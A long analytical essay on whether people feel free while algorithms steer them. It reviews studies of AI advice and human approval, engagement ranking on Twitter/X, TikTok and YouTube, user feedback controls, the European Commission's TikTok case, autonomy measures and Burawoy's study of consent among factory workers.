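Explaining the ranking may make her feel that she has less control rather than more. In the experiment by Margondai and colleagues, the business students felt slightly freer when the advice came with less explanation (3.84 out of 5) than when it came with detailed reasons (3.73). Margondai and colleagues suggest that a full list of reasons makes it look as though the AI has finished the analysis, leaving the person to approve it.

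The difference is too small to support a strong conclusion. A randomly chosen student who got the detailed reasons would report less autonomy than one from the other group only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The 95% interval around the 0.11-point gap runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.20, so the true difference could be close to zero. The difference was significant in only two of the six scenarios when each was tested separately, and the groups were practically identical (3.38 and 3.37) when students rated their autonomy in working with AI at the end. The decisions were also hypothetical. Most importantly for the dependence claim, the paper doesn't report whether students who felt freer were more likely to follow the advice, so a company could not conclude from this study that hiding its reasons would make people more compliant.

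People who can overrule an AI often do. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of a deliberately biased AI and could change their own. They switched 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. They kept their own answer in two-thirds of the disagreements, but switched often enough for the bias to matter. The analysts who worked with Anthropic's coding agent chose the option it favoured 86% of the time. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that the people judging faces had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

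Buijsman and colleagues explain why approval can be a weak safeguard even when the reviewer is conscientious. A radiologist can see that a patient moved during a scan and knows to distrust the image. AI output seldom shows such signs of trouble, and a bad recommendation looks as polished as a good one. Reviewers rely on sensing that something is wrong, so without those signs they may feel competent and in control while approving a mistake. The skill needed to catch mistakes can also fade. In one study they cite, finance professionals who relied more on decision software reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do the work without it. Buijsman and colleagues accept that some such losses are worthwhile, as when a programmer forgets how to write certain code by hand but gets more done with an assistant. The tradeoff is worse for someone whose job is to notice when the software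 is wrong.

An employer could measure how much independent judgment its recruiters add when they approve the software's ranking by hiding the ranking from them in a random sample of cases and comparing the results. If recruiters who can't see the ranking regularly choose people the software would have left off the shortlist, the software is making much of the decision when they can see it, however strongly they feel that the decision is theirs.

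## What engagement ranking does on real platforms, and how much users' controls change

Researchers have tested social media rankings by replacing a platform's ranking with another and comparing what people see, do and think under each. Unlike laboratory experiments, these tests use real posts and sometimes cover months of ordinary use.

### How a ranker scores a post

For each post it could show, a ranker estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of several actions, such as liking it or replying to it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

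score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. In March 2023, Twitter (renamed X that July) published the code for its ranker, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) recounts. The ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement. It weighted likes at 0.5, retweets at 1, replies at 13.5, and negative reactions, such as asking to see fewer similar posts or blocking the author, at −74.

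Suppose either of two posts could go at the top of a woman's feed. One is a friend's account of restoring an old boat, and the other is a stranger's jibe at the party she votes for. If asked, she would say she wants to see more posts like the first and fewer like the second. But she seldom has anything to say about boats, while jibes sometimes provoke her into replying. The table uses Twitter's weights for three actions and invented probabilities that she takes each one.

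| | Like (weight 0.5) | Retweet (weight 1) | Reply (weight 13.5) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's boat | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.255 |
| Stranger's jibe | 2% | 2% | 5% | 0.705 |

The jibe scores much higher than the post about the boat, although she is ten times as likely to like the boat post. If Twitter had given a reply the same weight as a retweet, the boat post would have scored 0.13 and the jibe 0.08.

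Her dislike of the jibe can count against it, but only if the system predicts that she will act on it. A negative reaction has a weight of −74, so the boat post would rank above the jibe if the predicted chance of such a reaction to the jibe were above about 0.6%. That threshold is low, but the prediction may never reach it for a user who doesn't know that she can ask for fewer such posts.

### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

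In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of mismatch in real feeds. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking had chosen for them. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then reviewed all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

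The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. The ranked tweets also made readers angrier and slightly worsened their opinion of those opponents. Yet people rated the ranked tweets marginally higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological selection only for political tweets, by 0.18.

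Twitter's own randomised tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. So the ranking steered people's behaviour in the direction the company wanted, while giving them hardly any more of what they said they valued. But these figures do not show that it gave them a worse feed, except on politics. People's stated preferences also aren't always a better guide to what they want than their behaviour, because someone judging tweets one at a time may answer as the reader she would like to be.

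Milli and colleagues also estimated what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. They re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preference might therefore have reduced people's contact with opposing views. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided this problem and greatly reduced hostility.

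The simulation drew on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. A platform could choose from far more, including civil posts by political opponents. The simulation also does not estimate how much less time people would have spent with the new feed, which is the loss Twitter would have cared about.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared X's ranking with users' general values rather than their opinions of single posts. They surveyed 715 users using a standard list of 19 values, including humility and hedonism. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026). Epstein suggests, according to 404 Media, that the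 system learns more from replies than from more common actions, so people who argue with a post are shown more posts like it.

This matches the example of the boat and the jibe. The effect was stronger among Democrats, who replied to the posts they disagreed with. The effect might also partly reflect which posts X promotes for other reasons. A clash of values doesn't prove that a post was unwelcome, since someone who values humility may enjoy arguing with someone who boasts.

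### What happens when someone changes the ranking

Audits like these compare posts, whereas field experiments measure what a ranking does to people.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed in the summer of 2023 and paid them to keep to it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people answered a final survey. Among those who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, 82% of those switched to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Those who switched also moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Their partisanship, feelings about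 the two parties and well-being did not measurably change.

Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political views. Gauthier and colleagues trace this partly to the accounts people followed. The ranking led some users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An earlier ranking may therefore have helped shape a chronological feed that looks like the user's own selection. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that this affects their chronological baseline too. Another possible reason for the asymmetry is that only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and people who change a default may respond differently from everyone else.

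These participants knew which feed they were on, and the ranking still shifted their views. This counts somewhat against the claim that steering has to go unnoticed to work, though they may well not have known the ranking's political slant. The increase in use is clearly a case of steering, but the political shift could be a by-product of ranking for engagement.

Gauthier and colleagues' result also changes how to read some well-known null results. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. They used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The participants had been using ranked feeds for years, and turning ranking off need not undo any effects it has already had. The null results therefore don't rule out a substantial political influence from ranking, though many commentators took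 them as evidence that its influence is small.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the newer experiments, tested five rankings meant to reduce hostility or inform people better. The 9,386 participants used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer around the 2024 election. Over six months, a browser extension gave some of them one of the five rankings. One ranking replaced political posts with others likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and another added news from reliable sources.

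Across all five, the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and about the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with an average rise of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. Their overall index of polarisation fell by only 0.03 standard deviations. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

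People spent almost as much time on each platform as before, about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19 seconds more on X. If a ranking with a different purpose can hold people's attention almost as well, the order of posts may matter less to a company than critics assume. However, the extension worked only on the 30 to 50 items that each platform had already picked, so the platforms' own ranking systems still had a large influence on what people saw. It also didn't change the feeds on people's phones.

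The records from these experiments can show that a ranking changed how long people stayed, whom they followed and, occasionally, what they thought, but neither team reports a measure of how free people felt. Click logs can't provide one, because people can click the same things whether or not they feel free. Stray and colleagues could have added such a measure without much difficulty, since they were already placing a survey question in people's feeds every week. A question about free choice would have shown whether people on a real platform feel equally free under different rankings, though not whether feeling free makes a ranking more effective.

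### Buttons that work for people who find them

The companies can reply that users don't have to accept the ranking because they can correct it. For instance, YouTube and TikTok both have a "Not interested" button.

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with volunteers in 2022. Lodewick (2022), in *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button doesn’t stop you from seeing videos you don’t want*, reported that liking or disliking a video had minimal impact on later recommendations. Mozilla estimated that "dislike" prevented 12% of unwanted recommendations, "Not interested" 11%, and telling YouTube not to recommend a channel 43%.

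A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result. Its automated accounts watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage but had little effect on the suggestions beside a video. YouTube may have improved the button in the meantime, but the tests also differed. Mozilla's volunteers had years of mixed viewing behind them, whereas the automated accounts had a single interest and rejected it every time. Mozilla's test therefore better reflects what people get from the button, even though the later audit better shows what it can do.

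The audit came with a survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% of whom did not know that the button existed. Among those who did, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. If every one of them got the full benefit, the average reduction across all users would be

0.56 × 0.83 × 0.88 ≈ 41%.

That is probably too generous, because few people press a button as tirelessly as a program does.

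Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a more tightly controlled test on TikTok. They copied an account's viewing history onto new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently from then on. In one experiment, all the accounts started with an established interest in cooking. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that marked it "Not Interested". The last figure is about the level for an account with no history.

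So the button works, at least for a persistent user. But TikTok puts it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, where many people would not think to look. The effect can also wear off. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, Kaplan and colleagues had some accounts go back to watching the topic they had rejected. The topic returned in 11 of the 15 runs if the account had only skipped it, and in five if it had used the button. This may help someone who has changed their mind about cooking, but it is more troubling for someone trying to give up betting, because the system may treat one lapse as a new preference.

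Automated accounts are imperfect stand-ins for people. Kaplan and colleagues note that theirs never took up a new interest to replace the old one, and that a real reduction can still fall short of what a user expects. They did not test TikTok's option to refresh the whole feed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) adds that such findings can go out of date quickly and are hard to reproduce. In that project, TikTok banned some of the automated accounts, and its records for most of the accounts were missing their likes and follows. Those made in the mobile app were recorded, so the missing data is less of a concern for Kaplan and colleagues, who used the app.

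Facebook has many settings, and people often don't know which ones exist. For *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online* (2020), Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues asked 75 people whether each of 35 settings existed. Twenty-four were real, and the researchers had made up the other 11. The average score was 23 out of 35, one fewer than a person would get by answering yes every time. About half the participants did no better than chance.

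The same team then watched 36 people look for six settings on their own accounts. Everyone struggled with at least one. Ten people who were trying to permanently delete an account chose the option that only deactivates it. But when the researchers showed people round the settings, 33 of the 35 who finished the tour changed something. Eight of them wrongly thought that turning off personalised adverts or removing an advertiser would mean seeing fewer adverts. Even before the tour, 86% had unfollowed somebody.

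Facebook has redesigned its settings since Hsu and colleagues collected these data in 2019, so the exact figures are out of date, but the survey is still relevant to the feeling of freedom. How much control the 75 participants felt they had did not predict how well they knew the settings, and the people who felt surest of their answers about the settings were not right more often. With so few participants, the study could have missed a weak link, but a strong one is unlikely.

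Companies probably offer these neglected controls because of pressures such as complaints and regulators, but they have little reason to advertise a control that gives the ranking less information. A critic might say the controls exist to make people feel free while the ranking carries on. That explanation fits placebo sliders, which are visible and do nothing, but not a button that works well and that nearly half of users have never heard of, because people can't get a feeling of control from something they don't know about.

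### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission is trying to make TikTok change its feed. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes three sets of preliminary findings that the Commission issued against the company in 2026 under the Digital Services Act. In February the Commission objected to addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender. The July findings concerned the protection of minors. On 6 November the Commission objected to "rabbit holes", in which the "For You" feed keeps recommending more of whatever a user has responded to.

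Preliminary findings are accusations, and the Commission must consider TikTok's reply before deciding. It had not decided by 16 November, when Dittmer (2026) discussed the case in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*. A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, cites a report that the parent company, ByteDance, hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

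The November findings deal most directly with ranking. The European Commission's notice, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, says that repetition becomes harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess this risk properly or take effective measures against it, which are separate duties under the Act. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. Officials told journalists that, as far as they knew, no regulator anywhere had previously taken enforcement action against a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

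Loupia (2026), in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*, writes that someone who presses "Not interested" under a weight-loss video may still get others. This is compatible with the large reduction Kaplan and colleagues measured. If weight-loss videos fell as far as cooking videos did, a user would still see nine or ten of them in every 200. That would hardly matter to most people, but it could matter a great deal to someone recovering from an eating disorder.

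In February the Commission also said that constantly rewarding people with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". This differs from Han's idea that people submit because they feel they are choosing. Someone on autopilot is barely choosing at all, and may not feel particularly free or unfree until she notices the time. The Commission doesn't need to decide which description is right, because the Act requires TikTok to assess and reduce the risks of its design. It could win without showing how free TikTok's users felt, or that feeling free kept them scrolling.

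## How free platform users say they feel

If a feeling of freedom keeps people on TikTok, its regular users should have that feeling. Researchers have asked users of several platforms whether they feel free, and the answers are mixed, partly because people can feel free in one respect and not in another. The wording of the question therefore matters.

### What the questionnaires measure

Psychologists who use self-determination theory measure autonomy by asking people how far they agree with statements about acting willingly and in line with their own goals. Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018), in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, adapt such questionnaires to technology. They warn against confusing autonomy with being in control, because people can willingly hand over control, as a passenger may when she sleeps on a night train.

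The Sense of Agency Scale measures the sense of control more directly. Its statements include "I am in full control of what I do" and "Nothing I do is actually voluntary". The sleeping passenger might score low on this scale and high on a self-determination scale.

In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed 161 papers on how people interact with computers and found that many use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, while few define either. Even Peters and colleagues describe autonomy at one point as "feeling agency". So a finding that a feed lowers people's sense of agency doesn't show that the feed makes them feel less autonomous.

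Researchers also use indirect measures, which don't require people to describe their feelings. In one laboratory task, a person presses a key and hears a tone a moment later. People tend to judge the gap as shorter when they pressed the key deliberately, so researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of agency. A feed has no single action and result to time, so some researchers ask people to guess how long they have been scrolling and treat a large error as a sign that they lost track of what they were doing.

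Asking people to guess how much time has passed is a rough substitute for measuring their agency. People absorbed in something enjoyable usually underestimate the time, but participants in the TikTok experiment described below overestimated it. If an error in either direction can count as lost agency, researchers can't use the task to tell whether someone was carried away, bored, or bad at guessing.

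### Free to tap, unfree to stop

Peters and colleagues' model, METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), distinguishes six "spheres" in which a technology can support or frustrate people's needs, including the need for autonomy. The table applies the model to the woman with the video app, using invented answers.

| Sphere | What it covers | How free she might feel |
|---|---|---|
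| Adoption | Deciding to get the app | Free, since nobody made her download it |
| Interface | Tapping, scrolling and searching | Very free, since everything responds at once |
| Task | Watching a particular video | Free, since she can skip it |
| Behaviour | What the app is for, here relaxing after work | Fairly free, though she often stays longer than she meant to |
| Life | Her life as a whole | Not very free, since she has stopped playing the cello |
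| Society | Effects on everyone, including people who don't use the app | Her own feelings don't settle this |

Peters and colleagues give a similar example of a casual game that satisfies people while they play but crowds out so much else that they feel less able to live by their values. They provide separate questionnaires for the interface, the task and life. Someone could give the interface the highest rating and still agree with a statement in the life questionnaire, "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should". *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* applies the same model to an AI video recommender and argues that analyzing only one sphere would miss such contradictions.

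Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the divisions between spheres are approximate, and their questionnaires need more testing. But the model exposes a gap in the evidence for the claim that people can feel free while an operator steers them. In the experiments with pre-selected survey options and the trial with Anthropic's coding agent, people rated how they felt about a particular decision. Those ratings don't measure how people feel about a habit that has taken up their evenings for years.

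### TikTok without autoplay

In *Am I in Control?*, Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) used a browser extension to change two features of TikTok's feed. Twenty people in their twenties, all current or recent users, logged into their own accounts on a tablet and tried four versions in varying order. One was standard TikTok. In another, each video stayed paused until they tapped it. A third stopped after a fixed number of videos until they chose to load more, and the last combined both changes. A researcher interrupted each session after 4 to 12 minutes.

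| Version | Sense of agency | Average overestimate of session length |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TikTok | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| Choose to load more | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Tap to play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both changes | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Having to tap raised the sense of agency by 0.69 points, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Choosing to load more made no clear difference. The time estimates varied too much between people to be very informative. If the standard sessions averaged eight minutes, people guessed about twelve and a half.

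On a scale that normally runs from 1 to 7, a score of 4.56 is slightly above the middle. These users felt moderately in control of standard TikTok, but less so than with any of the other three versions. This fits poorly with Han's argument, because the version TikTok offers everyone gave them the least sense of agency, and an easy change would have raised it.

The participants, though, did not prefer the version that most increased their sense of agency. They liked choosing to load more videos, but many found tapping every video a nuisance. One said they went on TikTok "to let myself be carried along". A person who wants that may give the feed a low score for agency and still be using it willingly. A defender of Han could reasonably say that this willingness is the kind of freedom Han means.

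The experiment can't show whether that willingness helps TikTok, because the researcher decided when each session ended and nobody could stay longer in one version than in another. People could also see what had changed, and having just tapped a button twenty times may have prompted them to report more control. Monge Roffarello and De Luca treat the results as preliminary.

### YouTube users who want more control, and some who don't

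*How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 120 American users, who typically watched for about 100 minutes a day. Each user named three things about the app that made them feel most in control of their time and three that made them feel least in control. Recommendations came up most often, and 77% of those mentions were complaints, as were 87% of the mentions of autoplay. Every mention of playlists and subscriptions was favourable.

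People complained about recommendations that missed their interests. When recommendations were good, users split almost evenly between those who felt well served by software that knew their tastes and those who said they couldn't resist one more video. So improving the recommendations may make some people feel freer and others less free, even if it keeps both groups watching.

In follow-up sessions, 13 users designed and judged changes to the app. They wanted more control when they had come for something specific, such as a recipe, and less when they only wanted to unwind. One complained that having to search would take longer.

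The survey could not show how many people feel in control overall, because everyone had to give examples of both kinds. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) comes closer, with a survey of 606 American users. Forty per cent said they were trying to take more control of their time on YouTube, and another 12% planned to within six months. Forty-five per cent had no such plans and already felt in control. The remaining 3% had no such plans and either did not feel in control or weren't sure.

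The share of users who feel in control could be anywhere from 45% to 97%, because the researchers asked only people with no plans to change whether they felt in control. People who are cutting down may feel in control for that reason. About half of the users surveyed were dissatisfied enough to want more control, which is unexpected given Han's description of contented users.

Lukoff, Rao and colleagues then built an app that played YouTube videos in three versions. "Explore" opened on an endless page of popular videos, played the next one automatically and added the word "viral" to every search. "Focus" opened on a search bar and showed recommendations only if the user asked for them. "Switch" let people move between the two. Forty-six people who wanted to change their habits used each version for a week, and the app regularly asked them how in control they had felt just after a session.

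| Version | Felt control, from 1 to 7 | Minutes watched per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4.1 | 117 |
| Focus | 5.0 | 145 |
| Switch | 5.4 | 107 |

(All figures are medians. The paper calls the difference in felt control between Explore and Focus significant but prints p = 0.14. The reported Z of 2.71 gives a p of about 0.007, which the correction for multiple comparisons doubles to just under 0.014, so a zero has probably gone missing.)

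People felt most in control of Switch but spent the least time on it, whereas in the first two rows, more control went with more time. This may be partly because Switch always came last, when the novelty may have worn off. The participants could also watch as much as they liked on the ordinary YouTube app.

Watch time is a poor measure here of how much a platform steers people. People in Focus watched longer partly because they stayed with each video they started, and they found most of those videos by searching. They picked a median of one video from the homepage recommendations, compared with six in Explore. This shows how someone can spend more time on a platform while following fewer of its suggestions. It doesn't show that feeling in control made people resist the recommendations, because Focus hid them.

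### Facebook users who found out about the ranking

In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) studied how people react when they learn that Facebook ranks their news feed. Of 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, 25 had believed that their feed contained everything their friends posted. Some had thought that a friend was hiding posts from them, when Facebook's software had left the posts out.

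The researchers showed each person a list of all their friends' posts beside the posts that had reached their feed. Many were shocked or angry. When allowed to correct the selection, participants moved 43% of their friends to a different level of prominence but only 17% of the posts they reviewed. By the end, more than half had come to appreciate the filtering, because much of what it removed didn't interest them.

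Two to six months later, 30 of them answered a follow-up by email. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. Twenty-one had begun trying to influence it, for example by sorting posts by date or thinking harder about what they "liked". Three said they used Facebook less, including one who had quit because she felt lied to.

Eslami and colleagues conclude that knowing about the algorithm strengthened people's feelings of control. That may be right, but the two follow-up questions were about satisfaction and use, so the evidence is comments people volunteered. One participant felt "less empowered" because Facebook could change the rules at any time. The study also had no comparison group, and a quarter of the original participants didn't reply.

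Even so, if Facebook had kept these people because they did not know about the filter, we would expect more of them to leave once they did. Learning that a filter exists does not tell users what it is for, so this is a weak test of that explanation. A user who "likes" posts to keep her sister in the feed also gives Facebook more information about herself, as König says of user controls in general.

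### Knowing it and staying anyway

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. Some of them, chosen at random, could set daily time limits on their apps. The limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override them. They weren't paid to use the tool, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits for the rest of the twelve weeks. The group's use of social media, YouTube and web browsers fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool.

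It is hard to explain why people would pay to restrict themselves if they felt entirely free to stop. They also knew roughly what they would do. Members of the comparison group, when asked to predict their own future use, guessed only about 4% too low. (The researchers had just reminded them of their recent use, which made the guess easier.)

In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) use an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. They start from the 22 minutes that the limits removed. Because using an app today makes people want it more tomorrow, they calculate that removing self-control problems for good would reduce use by a little over twice as much. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade.

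Participants varied widely around these averages. About 42% wanted no change in their phone use, while roughly as many wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants had answered Facebook and Instagram adverts in 2020, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so the tool would probably have less effect on people who found it on their phones by themselves.

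The experiment also left the apps unchanged, so it shows that people use them more than they planned to, but not how much of the excess the companies cause. Some of it may come from self-control problems that people also have with pastimes such as card games.

Other users stay because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez and Roth asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, with real payments at stake. If other students stayed on, the average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But the average user would pay $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram.

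Those users face the same coordination problem as La Boétie's subjects, though with much less at stake. The study didn't measure whether they felt free, and a student may enjoy scrolling through an app she wishes nobody had invented. But she stays because she doesn't want to be the only one who leaves, and she could have that reason whether or not she felt free.

### Resignation

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), Draper and Turow suggest that some people also go along with platforms because they feel unable to control what companies know about them, even though they want to. In a 2015 survey of about 1,500 American adults by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 58% agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little.

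A resigned user has noticed the influence and objects to it, but doesn't resist because she thinks resisting would be a waste of effort. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this attitude, for example by writing in jargon and by using the name "privacy policy" for documents that explain how they will share people's data. Two of Eslami's participants spoke similarly. One said users just receive what Facebook gives them, and the other described being like a mouse in an experiment and being "okay with it".

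Resigned and contented users look the same in a click log, but if both were offered an effective way to refuse, only the resigned user should take it. If the dependence claim is right, having that option would also make people feel freer, and so make those who decide to stay easier to steer.

A rough real-world example comes from Apple, which in 2021 began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By most estimates, a clear majority of those asked refused. Many had presumably put up with tracking for years, which fits resignation better than enthusiasm, although some had probably never known about it. Both this example and Draper and Turow's evidence concern personal data, so it is unclear how many people are similarly resigned to the order of videos in a feed.

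### People who overestimate their own addiction

People can also be wrong about being unfree, so these findings may not mean that users see their situation more clearly than the critics assume. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, Anderson and Wood (2025) surveyed 380 American Instagram users. Eighteen per cent agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% reported enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think most of the others had a strong habit, such as opening the app whenever they sat down on a bus.

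In a second study of 824 users, researchers prompted some people to think of their own use as an addiction. Those people then felt less control over it and blamed themselves more. Reports of feeling trapped may therefore partly reflect how newspapers and politicians talk about phones.

Anderson and Wood's result contradicts Allcott and colleagues less than it seems to. Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" in an economist's sense, meaning a habit combined with difficulty sticking to one's plans, and most people with that combination would not meet a clinical standard. They also observed people setting limits and keeping them for weeks, which is harder to explain by the popularity of the word "addiction". But Anderson and Wood's result is a good reason not to treat "I can't stop" as a measure of how hard it is for someone to stop using an app, just as "I chose this" doesn't show that nobody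 influenced the choice.

### Where this leaves the three versions

The claim that people feel free while being controlled is true of some people and some products, but it describes platform users in general poorly. Many YouTube users apparently feel in control, and the TikTok users leaned that way. But people felt noticeably more in control when a tap replaced autoplay, so at least one common design for holding attention seems to reduce that feeling. If autoplay also makes people watch longer, as companies presumably believe, then it steers them in a way they can feel.

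The evidence supports the concealment claim less well, at least in its simple form. People who set binding limits on an app know that they spend more time on it than they want to. A narrower version of the claim could still be true, in which people notice the lost hour but not the particular choices of video that caused it. Neither the time-limit experiment nor the follow-up with Facebook users tests that version.

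None of these findings refutes the dependence claim, because none of the studies compares a ranking's influence on people who feel free with its influence on people who don't. Someone who feels trapped and watches for three hours might have watched for four if she had felt free. But Han makes a stronger claim when he writes that the feeling of freedom "secures" the regime. If a large minority of users feel trapped and stay anyway, habit, other people's presence and resignation must help keep them there.

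A defender of Han can reply that only freedom in the moment matters. An app steers people one tap at a time, and a user who feels free at each tap will keep tapping, whatever she later tells a researcher about her week. This reply is sensible under METUX, which allows how free she feels at each tap to differ from how free she feels about her week. The best evidence against it is that people felt least in control of the most feed-like designs even when researchers asked within a minute or so of their last video. But the researchers asked about the session, so the answers don't measure how people felt at each tap.

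An experiment could test the reply by randomly giving people an engagement-ranked or chronological feed and randomly showing them one of two short messages when they open the app. One message would remind them that they can skip or stop whenever they like, and the other would be a neutral remark of the same length. Participants would rate how free they feel at random moments during the week, then rate the week as a whole when it ends. If the reply is right, the reminder should raise the momentary ratings and widen the gap in viewing time between the two feeds, even among people who feel unfree about their week.

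Another group could read a passage like Anderson and Wood's, which should make people feel less free about the habit without changing the app. If the passage shrinks the gap between the rankings and the reminder doesn't, how free people feel about the habit matters more than how free they feel at each tap. The passage would also warn people about the app, so a separate group should get a warning that doesn't mention addiction. Asking people how they feel interrupts them and gives them a chance to stop, so some users should never see the questions. A platform could run all of this within a few weeks. Outside researchers would probably have to use a browser extension, which would miss most of the time people spend on their phones.

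## Ride-hailing drivers: fieldwork on consent under algorithmic management

The longest studies of people managed by software concern ride-hailing drivers, who carry passengers booked through apps such as Uber and Lyft. A driver may depend on the app to pay her rent, which gives the company more power over her than a video app has over its viewers. Yet the companies advertise the job as independence. *Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) quotes a Lyft advertisement that reads "Maybe the best boss you've ever had is you". Sociologists have asked whether a feeling of choice helps to keep drivers working, an idea they took from a study of a factory.

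### The game of making out

In 1974 Michael Burawoy, then a doctoral student, took a job as a machine operator in south Chicago. In a 2016 interview, Social Science Bites' *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace*, he recalls wondering why his colleagues worked so hard for so little reward, whereas industrial sociologists usually wanted to know why workers were lazy.

His answer, in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), was that they had turned the work into a game. The company set a quota for each job and paid a bonus for output above it, but operators who fell short still got a guaranteed minimum. With an invented minimum of $5 an hour, an operator would earn $5 at either 60% or 100% of the quota, $6.25 at 125% and $7 at 140%. Operators called earning the bonus "making out". Minotakis explains that each operator chose a personal target, up to a ceiling of 140% that everyone recognised.

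*"Making Out" While Driving* (Lindsey Cameron, 2022) describes some of the tactics. On a "stinker", a job too hard to earn a bonus on, operators settled for the minimum. On "gravy" they could take more breaks, or speed up and build a reserve. People would stop playing the game if the result was either certain or pure luck.

To play, operators had to take the quotas for granted, much as chess players accept how a knight moves. They competed with each other for the better machines, and foremen helped them make out. Burawoy thought the game did more than the money to give workers and managers a common interest. (He was applying Althusser's theory of ideology to the shop floor.)

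When Burawoy asked workers why they worked so hard, they were furious because they didn't think they were working hard. He took their reaction as a sign of how clever the system was. They may also have disliked being asked by a newcomer who, as he said himself, was so incompetent that he could have killed somebody.

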